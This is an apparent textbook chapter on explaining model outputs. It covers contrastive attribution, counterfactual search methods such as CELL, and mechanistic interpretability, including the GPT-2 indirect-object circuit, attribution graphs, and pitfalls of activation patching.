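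Contrastive attribution is most useful when there are many possible outputs. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so "why this token?" combines questions about grammar, meaning and style. In Yin and Neubig's main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because a verb after it must end in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well. The contrastive scores point to "dog" as the reason for "barking" rather than "crying", and to "stop" as the reason for "barking" rather than "walking".

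Contrastive erasure subtracts the effect that a token has on the foil from its effect on the fact:

aᵢ = [q(P | x) − q(P | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(Q | x) − q(Q | x₋ᵢ)]

Here q is the model's output for a token, such as its logit, and x₋ᵢ is the prompt with token i zeroed out. Suppose the logits of "barking" and "crying" are 8 and 5. Zeroing out "from" lowers them to 3 and 0, so "from" scores 5 − 5 = 0. Zeroing out "dog" changes them to 5 and 6, so "dog" scores 3 − (−1) = 4. Ordinary erasure, which measures only the change in the logit of "barking", would rank "from" first with 5 and "dog" second with 3.

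The gradient version takes the gradient of the difference between the two outputs:

gᵢ = ∂[q(P | x) − q(Q | x)] / ∂eᵢ

The score of token i is either the sum of the absolute values of the entries of gᵢ, which is unsigned, or the dot product of gᵢ with the embedding eᵢ, which is the contrastive form of gradient times input.

If q is the logit, the difference has a simple meaning. The total that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both tokens, so it cancels and

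q(P | x) − q(Q | x) = log [p(P | x) / p(Q | x)]

The scores therefore concern only how much more likely P was than Q, regardless of the rest of the vocabulary. The formulas also show that contrastive attribution is ordinary attribution applied to the difference between two outputs, so it keeps the weaknesses of whichever method it extends. It would add nothing for the scorer, because the margin by which (3, 1) passes is the score minus 2, and subtracting a constant does not change any attribution score.

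### Tests of contrastive attribution

Yin and Neubig first tested their methods on BLiMP, a collection of minimally different English sentence pairs, one grammatical and the other not. In the pair "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", for example, the word "teenagers" determines which sentence is correct. For five grammatical phenomena, covering 12 sets of pairs by their count (their table lists 11), they wrote rules to pick out the deciding word, then checked how highly each explanation ranked it. Overall, contrastive scores ranked it higher than ordinary scores did for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. Ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the contrastive advantage was larger when the deciding word was further from the predicted one.

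This shows that the explanations agree with grammar, but not that they are faithful to the model. If GPT-2 had chosen "themselves" for a bad reason, a faithful explanation would have failed the test.

In their second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. GPT-2 was right in half of the cases. The students gave 4,000 answers in all, some without seeing an explanation and the rest after seeing one of four kinds.

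| Explanation shown | Accuracy, all cases (%) | GPT-2 right (%) | GPT-2 wrong (%) | Students found it useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions led to significantly higher accuracy, but the gain is about 1.5 percentage points over the ordinary versions and three to four over no explanation. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did little better than chance, with or without an explanation. The contrastive versions improved the students' opinion of the explanations much more than their accuracy, and making erasure contrastive raised the share they found useful by 18 points. The students also saw an explanation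 of the output they had to guess, which could have given it away. Yin and Neubig think this is less of a problem for scores than for other kinds of explanation.

A third analysis grouped foils by the context words that counted against them. When the fact was "he", feminine pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself" formed a group. When it was "black", one group was mostly colours and another mostly nationalities and places. So GPT-2 seems to use similar evidence to rule out similar words, and the evidence for "black" depends on whether the foil is "white" or "Asian".

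Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the contrast inside the model, which makes theirs a white-box method. It is for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. In the last step of a neural classifier, the logit of each label is the dot product of a hidden vector h with that label's weight vector w. P therefore beats Q exactly when u · h is positive, where u = w_P − w_Q. Any part of h at right angles to u supports both labels equally, so Jacovi and colleagues remove it by projecting h onto u:

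C(h) = (u · h / u · u) u

If h = (1, 5), w_P = (2, 1) and w_Q = (0, 1), the logits are 7 and 5, and u is (2, 0). The projection turns h into (1, 0), which gives logits of 2 and 0. P still leads by 2 because the projection removed only the second coordinate, which had added 5 to both logits.

They then remove a feature, such as a phrase, and measure how far P's share of the combined probability of P and Q falls. In one experiment, a model classified whether a hypothesis followed from a premise (entailment), contradicted it, or did neither (neutral). Such models are known to rely on word overlap, where the premise contains all the hypothesis's content words. Removing information about overlap reduced the share of "entailment" by 0.433 against "neutral" but by only 0.006 against "contradiction". The model apparently used overlap to distinguish related sentences from unrelated ones, but hardly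 at all to distinguish agreement from contradiction. A single attribution score for "entailment" would not have shown this difference. The method removes only information that a linear formula could read from the hidden vector, so the experiment may have missed other effects of overlap.

### Finding a change that changes the output

A counterfactual explanation describes an input that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to know how the model works to act on this.

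To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x and a desired output y′, Wachter and colleagues solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises outputs far from y′, and d penalises inputs far from x. In practice, the software minimises over x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Despite the paper's title, the search uses gradients, which make it efficient, but the finished explanation mentions nothing inside the model.

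They suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median in the data. Dividing by it makes changes cheaper in features that vary a lot. Adding absolute differences, instead of squares, favours solutions that change a few features and leave the rest alone, which are easier to explain to people. For the scorer at (3, 1), the nearest counterfactual lowers x1 to just below 2. At (3, 3), where leave-one-out gave both inputs a score of 0, it lowers both.

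The absence of a feature can also help explain a classification. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, look for the minimal features that must be present in an input, and the minimal features that must be absent, to justify its classification. They call the absent features pertinent negatives. A handwritten 1 with a bar across the top would be a 7, so the missing bar is part of the reason for reading it as a 1. Deleting parts of the input can't reveal this reason, because the bar isn't there to delete. They tested their method on handwritten digits, procurement fraud and brain activity, and report that experts found the explanations easy to understand and evaluate.

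### CELL and generated text

A classifier has a list of labels from which to choose a foil. With a language model, the set of possible responses is practically endless, and few of them would interest anyone as foils. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, therefore let the user specify a property that the new response should have, such as contradicting the original one. CELL, the counterfactual method in the toolkit of Wei and colleagues, then searches for a contrastive prompt, a slightly changed prompt whose response has that property. The search needs only text from the model. Formally, for an original prompt x₀ it tries to solve

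minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

LLM(x) is the model's response to prompt x. The function f counts the edits, where an edit masks some consecutive words and has a smaller language model, the infiller, write something in their place. The scoring function g measures the property, and δ is the threshold it has to reach. Luss and colleagues use three scoring functions:

- Preference uses a model trained to predict how helpful a response is. The score is the difference between its ratings of the two responses.
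- Contradiction uses a classifier that estimates the probability that one text contradicts another. The score is the probability that the new response contradicts the original, minus the probability that the original contradicts itself, which should be close to zero.
- For summaries, the score is 0.2a + 0.8(1 − b), where a is the similarity of the two prompts and b the similarity of the two responses, both measured by shared word sequences.

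The simpler of the two algorithms, m-CELL, edits one part of the prompt at a time, runs the model on each edited version, keeps the edit with the highest score, and repeats this on the remaining parts. A prompt with n parts takes up to n(n + 1)/2 runs. If each word is a part, that is up to 210 runs for a 20-word prompt and 80,200 for a 400-word document.

CELL works within a fixed budget of runs. In each round it starts from several edited prompts, some new and some left over from earlier rounds. It tries further edits of each, keeps the best half, and uses more runs on those. It stops when a response passes the threshold or the budget is used up. On news articles, the number of runs levelled off as the articles grew longer, while m-CELL needed a two-minute time limit.

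### How well CELL finds contrasts

Luss and colleagues compared CELL with a simple baseline in which they prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to edit a prompt as little as possible so that the new response would contradict the original one. They tested both methods on the same model's responses to 500 prompts about moral questions. Across seven settings of the model's randomness, the responses to CELL's edited prompts contradicted the originals in 75 to 85% of cases, against 12 to 15% for the baseline. Another language model judged CELL's edited prompt closer in meaning to the original in 51 to 61% of cases, and the baseline's closer in 36 to 48%.

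The gap in contradictions is large, but the comparison favored CELL. The baseline made one attempt per prompt, while CELL could make many and keep the best. A classifier judged the contradictions, and CELL had searched for responses that score well on that kind of measure. The baseline also relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to edit prompts, and a much stronger model would probably do better.

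The flip rate is the share of searches that find a contrastive prompt. The edit distance is the number of word changes divided by the length of the original prompt. Each cell of the following table gives the figure for Llama-3.1-8B first, then the figure for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Words masked at a time | Preference: flip rate | Preference: edit distance | Contradiction: flip rate | Contradiction: edit distance |
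|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.58, 0.66 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.21, 0.22 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.26, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.68, 0.78 | 0.32, 0.32 |

CELL usually finds an edited prompt that passes the threshold, but the edit is not always small. For contradictions, the average edit changed between a fifth and a third of the words, or about three to five words in a prompt of 15. When an edit changes several words, the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. CELL also stops at the first prompt that passes, so it may miss a smaller edit.

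### Choosing among counterfactuals

Even a perfect search can find more than one closest counterfactual. The scorer rejects (1, 1) but would accept if either x1 or x2 rose to 2. Both changes are equally small and both counterfactuals are true, but someone who hears only one will think that the other input can't help. If x1 varies twice as much as x2 in the data, the change to x1 counts as smaller under the distance measure of Wachter and colleagues. The explanation then depends on the data used to measure distance as well as on the scorer.

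Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what they are able to change. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that they would have got the loan if they had been ten years younger, but a counterfactual about savings would be more useful. Ordinary explanations raise a similar problem too, because there is nearly always more than one causal difference between fact and foil, and Lipton leaves open how his rule should handle several.

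A counterfactual shows that one change would have been enough to alter the output, not that the output depended on nothing else. Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a small network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, asking what would have made each prediction exactly average. Once they required race to be either black or white, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race, which is evidence that the predictions depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues point out that this doesn't show race was irrelevant.

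The same experiment produced impossible inputs. The network's input for race was 0 for white and 1 for black. For one white student, with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the first search changed race to 0.9. When the researchers ruled out such values, the search returned a grade average of −1.6. They had used plain squared distance, which treats one point of grade average like one point on the exam, although grade averages cover a much smaller range. After they adjusted for each feature's spread, the counterfactual was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1, which a real student could have.

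### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. With images, the alteration can be almost invisible to people. Wachter and colleagues note that one well-known attack, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, which they call a counterfactual by another name. Luss and colleagues likewise say that their optimisation problem generalises both contrastive explanations and adversarial attacks.

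An adversarial example correctly shows that the model's output depended on the changed pixels, but it is a poor explanation. Most attacks change many pixels by tiny amounts, so the difference has no short description, and the resulting image is unlike any real one. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual should come from a possible world as well as a close one. They thought no one yet knew how to guarantee this for images, and considered counterfactuals unreliable as explanations there.

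Counterfactual methods therefore also require the changed input to be realistic. In CELL, the infiller meets this requirement by writing natural-sounding text. This can hide some of what affects a model's output, because a model may also react to things that no natural text contains. If an answer depended on a meaningless string of characters, an infiller that writes only ordinary English would be unlikely to reveal this.

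### A different answer or a different question?

Wei and colleagues demonstrate CELL on the prompt "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?", to which the model answered "Airline". After 10 of a maximum of 50 runs, CELL replaced "way to" with "price to", and the answer became "$1,099". The classifier that scores the responses changed its label from "neutral" to "contradiction", so the search counted as a success.

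This probably doesn't explain the original answer. The edit is small, but it turns a question about transport into one about cost. The two answers are also compatible, since a flight can be the best way to travel and cost $1,099. The demonstration shows that the model's answer depended on the word "way", which would be useful to know if we suspected that the model answered "Airline" to every question about travel. But a traveller who asks why the model answered "Airline" more likely wants to know why it didn't answer "train".

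In Lipton's and Miller's accounts, the person asking supplies the foil, which shows what they expected or don't understand. A CELL user chooses only a property, and the search supplies the foil. The optimisation problem doesn't require the new response to be a possible answer to the original prompt. One of the examples in Luss and colleagues also has this problem. When asked about the worst part of its job, the model gave an uninformative answer, and CELL got an informative one by asking about the most important part instead. The difference may reflect how the model handles negative questions, but the informative response answers a different question from the original.

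This could also account for some of CELL's success with the preference score. The score rates both responses as answers to the original prompt, so an edit that changes the subject will usually produce a response that is rated less helpful. "$1,099" is a bad answer to a question about the best way to travel, whatever led the model to output "Airline". Flip rates of 0.88 to 0.95 may therefore include many such cases, and the published averages don't show how many.

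CELL's formulation allows a remedy, because the scoring function can be anything the user can measure. The user could choose a function that gives a high score only to responses that recommend the train, and could forbid edits to the question itself. If the search then found that adding "I am afraid of flying" changed the answer to "train", the explanation would be that the model output "Airline" rather than "train" because nothing in the prompt counted against flying. This explanation is a pertinent negative and answers the traveller's question.

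## Mechanistic explanation: what happens inside the model

Network A gives every input the same score as network B does, but the two networks compute it with different hidden units, so each needs its own mechanistic explanation.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science have defined mechanisms in several ways. The widely cited *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. Its examples come from neurobiology and molecular biology, but the definition also fits Network A. The network's entities are a hidden unit, which computes how far x1 exceeds x2 (or zero if it doesn't), and an output unit, which adds its inputs. The organisation is the wiring, which sends the hidden unit's result and x2 to the output unit. The same two units would compute something else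 if the connection from the hidden unit had a negative weight, so a list of entities and activities is not enough to explain what the network computes.

"Regular" means that a mechanism works the same way under similar conditions, so a mechanistic explanation of one output also implies something about other outputs.

*Mechanisms in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how researchers discover mechanisms. They use decomposition to divide a system into parts and operations, and localization to match each operation to the part that performs it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explainable AI has mostly used a divide-and-conquer strategy, which doesn't show how a trained system works as a whole. They think safety requires understanding the whole system, and recommend the coordinated discovery strategies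 of the life sciences.

A mechanism explains how a model computes an output, but not why training produced that mechanism. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* therefore treats the study of training as a separate source of explanations.

### How researchers look for a mechanism

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it, such as the difference between two logits.
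2. Divide the model into parts.
3. Find the parts that affect the number.
4. Work out what each of these parts does.
5. Predict the results of further interventions on the parts, and check them.

The simplest way to find the relevant parts is ablation, which removes a part or sets its activation to zero. On the input (3, 1), the unit that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) has an activation of 2 in both networks. Zeroing it changes the score from 3 to 1 in Network A and from 3 to 2 in Network B. The scorer accepts at 2 or above, so the decision changes only in Network A.

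Zero is an arbitrary replacement, though. Mean ablation instead uses the part's average activation over a set of inputs. This unit's average is 1.25 over the four inputs in the table that introduced the two networks. Using that value gives scores of 2.25 in Network A and 2.625 in Network B, and both networks still accept. Whether Network A needed its hidden unit to accept (3, 1) therefore depends on what replaces the unit's activation, much as an attribution score depends on the baseline.

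Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the model. The effect of patching an activation a from input x′ into a run on input x is

effect = F(x; a ← a(x′)) − F(x)

Here F is the number that measures the behaviour, and F(x; a ← a(x′)) is its value when the model processes x but a has the value it had for x′. On (5, 1), the same hidden unit has an activation of 4. Patching this value into the run on (3, 1) raises the score to 5 in Network A and to 4 in Network B, so the effects are 2 and 1. Ablation shows that a part matters, while patching can also show what information it carries, because the researcher chooses how x and x′ differ.

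A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see whether the model can still do the task.

### How GPT-2 small finds "Mary"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper studks how GPT-2 small continues one type of sentence. For example, the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". GPT-2 small was released in 2019 and was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models by the time of the study.

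GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it computes a query and compares it with a key at every earlier position to determine how much to attend to that position. It then copies a transformed version of the information there, called the value. Each layer also contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of simple units that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position, and add their results to it.

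Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. As their measure, they used the difference between the two names' logits, which averaged 3.56 in favor of the right name and corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a variant of activation patching that isolates the effect of one head on one later part of the model. They replace the head's activation with the one it has on a sentence with three unrelated names, while keeping all other heads at their original activations. They record the input the later part would now receive, then run the original sentence again, changing only that input. If the later part is the final output, the result is the head's direct effect on the logits.

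Only a few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect. Three of them, which Wang and colleagues called name mover heads, raised the right name's lead. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the result favoured most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

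Next they asked why the name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John". They used path patching into the name movers' queries and found four earlier heads that steer attention away from "John". These are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. The S-inhibition heads depended on other heads that detect the repetition of "John". The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
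|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | record, at "went", that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | at the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | carry that signal to the last word and steer attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
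| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | take over if the name movers are ablated |

The circuit finds the names, excludes the repeated one and outputs the remaining one. To test what the S-inhibition heads transmit, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' activations from altered sentences. When these sentences had random names in the same positions, the right name's lead fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the repeated name but swapped the positions of the first two names, the lead became −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The heads therefore transmit both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and the position matters more.

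### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues used three criteria. They call the first faithfulness, using the term more narrowly than elsewhere in this subject. It compares the average lead F of the circuit C with that of the full model M. When they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the lead was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's lead.

This test is weak, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, with a gap of 0.1. When the researchers ablated all three name movers in the full model, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when a document states a fact twice. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

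Their second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit to behave like the model even when both are damaged. For any set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. It was small when they chose K at random or removed one class at a time, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original lead. So the model contains other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The third criterion, minimality, requires every head to make a difference, and each one changed the lead by at least 1% once other heads had been ablated.

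A more practical test is whether the account predicts the model's mistakes. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two original sentences, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that some heads behaved unexpectedly on them.

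The circuit explains how attention heads route the names, but not what the MLPs contribute. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, while ablating all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

The case has since become a standard exercise, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark. An AI agent that rediscovers this circuit may be recalling it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit in detail, although it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

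### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are large parts that do many unrelated things. Even a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build a substitute for the model out of parts that are easier to interpret. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units are called features, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them inactive on any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.

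For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then add the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes" and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These adjustments guarantee that the substitute reproduces the original's activations and output on that prompt exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

An attribution graph shows how active features, prompt tokens and error nodes affect one another and the output. The connection from source s to target t has the strength

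A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the weight between the two in the substitute for this prompt. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to its target. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input before it applies its threshold. Despite the name, an attribution graph is a mechanistic explanation, because it gives scores to connections inside the model as well as to the input.

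*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", and a more direct path ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

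They tested this on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step representing the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

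### How much the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues report several measures of the gap between the substitute and the original. Some come from a small 18-layer model they used for development.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Substitute without adjustments predicts the same next token (18-layer model) | 50% |
| Error in reproducing MLP outputs (18-layer model, 10 million features) | about 11.5% |
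| Error in reproducing MLP outputs (Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features) | 21.7% |
| Completeness score of a representative graph | 0.80 |
| Replacement score of the same graph | 0.61 |

The 50% figure was measured on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest predictions. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt rather than to an error node. These scores are for full graphs, which can have millions of connections. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers completeness by about a fifth.

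Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one failure, Claude refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

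The graphs fail in another way because they hold the attention patterns fixed. When Claude answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph mainly shows that it chose B because a feature marked that option as correct. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happens largely through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

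The graphs also show only active features, but an output may depend on a feature that stayed inactive, much as recognizing a handwritten 1 may depend on a missing bar. Claude has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

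### A shared format for reasoning

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for a type of representation that many mechanisms use. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to write, either now or later. For each layer they compute

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

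where h(t) is the residual stream at that layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same or a later position. They average over positions and 1,000 varied prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by J, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens's word list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. With the J-space (the representations that the lens picks out) suppressed, models could still write fluently and understand their input, but struggled with complex reasoning. This intervention matters more than the word lists, which show only what an activation tends to make the model write.

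Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They are outside Anthropic, but they had exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers, and Gurnee and colleagues changed their paper partly in response. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison, such as the absence of the feedback loops through which the brain's workspace is thought to operate. The lens also handles only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

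The finding identifies a kind of part and its general role. Explaining a particular output mechanistically also requires tracing how the model wrote a concept into the J-space and which later parts used it.

### Parts with several functions

The definition of a mechanism assigns activities to parts, but the same part of a neural network may have different functions in different tasks. For example, earlier research had described how induction heads continue repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the heads' output instead helps to locate a repeated name.

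This means that a label such as "induction head" is a poor guide to what a part does in a new case. That doesn't undermine the concept of a mechanism, because a part has its function within a particular mechanism. Reuse can even make researchers' work easier. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, uses much the same circuit to make verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. However, a researcher who has examined a part on only one task can't assume that ablating it will affect only that task.

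Using finer parts doesn't remove the difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found only features that were active on some. They often had to group such features by hand, so the groups depend on their judgement.

### When patching misleads

Patching can produce the expected output by a route that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, shows this with a network that has three hidden units. Suppose that for an input x the units are

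h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

and the output is 2·h2 + h3. The output is always x, and it depends entirely on h3, since h1 has no connection to the output and h2 is always zero.

Researchers often patch along a direction, which is a combination of several units. For example, we can patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1 along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally. The runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2. The patch spreads this difference equally over the two units, so h1 rises from 1 to 3 and h2 from 0 to 2. The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h3. The patch produces this output by activating h2, which is normally inactive, so the result doesn't show that the direction carries the information about the input.

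One check is to remove the disconnected unit from the direction and patch again. This leaves only h2, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Another check is to patch both units completely, which sets h1 to 5, leaves h2 at 0 and does not change the output. Looking for unusually large changes in the activations may not help. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching along a direction never changes the activations by more than the natural difference between the two runs.

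The same thing happens in real models. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs that reduced the lead of "Mary" by 46.7% when patched, while patching the entire MLP increased the lead by 8%. In reply, Wu and colleagues argued that such effects can still be meaningful, partly because an explanation that lets people predict and control the model remains useful. That is a good reason to use the direction for control, but it does not help someone who wants to know how the model produced its output, because the idle route played no part in that.

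### When the substitute differs from the model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so even a complete graph can be wrong about the original. If Network B were the substitute for Network A, it would match every output, but a careful study of B would still describe the wrong hidden units. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this risk by training the transcoder to match the MLP outputs at every layer, not just the final output.

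The substitute may still reach an answer through different steps than the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to a single early layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong about these steps if the original model does go through all seven.

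Ameisen and colleagues measured how far the substitute departs from the original by making the same changes in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. A graph is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about nearby steps but is less reliable for long chains.

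Experiments on the original model can test the graph, but the way Lindsey and colleagues intervene guarantees that some of the effects on features will agree with it. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether full access to a network is enough to single out one mechanistic explanation. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units, which was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

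The circuit-first strategy, one of two tested, looks for a circuit, a part of the network that does the task alone, then interprets its units as logic gates (operations such as AND and OR). Of the possible circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Together they had 45,543 interpretations consistent with their activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for units in the network that could implement its steps. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether either input is true, then excludes the case where both are. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then accepts either. To test a match, the researchers patch values from other inputs into both the algorithm and the network and check whether the outputs still agree. They tried only two algorithms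 and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Despite these results, there is a fact about what the network did. Anyone with full access can list every activation and operation, and there is only one such list. A mechanistic explanation is a simplified description of what is on that list, and Méloux and colleagues show that the standard tests don't pick out a unique one.

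The circuit results are also less worrying than they look, because a part of the network that can compute XOR alone may not be the part that the whole network relies on. Wang and colleagues discuss a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and uses either result. Each circuit passes the faithfulness test, but a description is complete only if it includes both. Many of the 85 circuits would probably fail the completeness test for this reason. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because the strategy that produced them already involves testing explanations by intervening inside the network.

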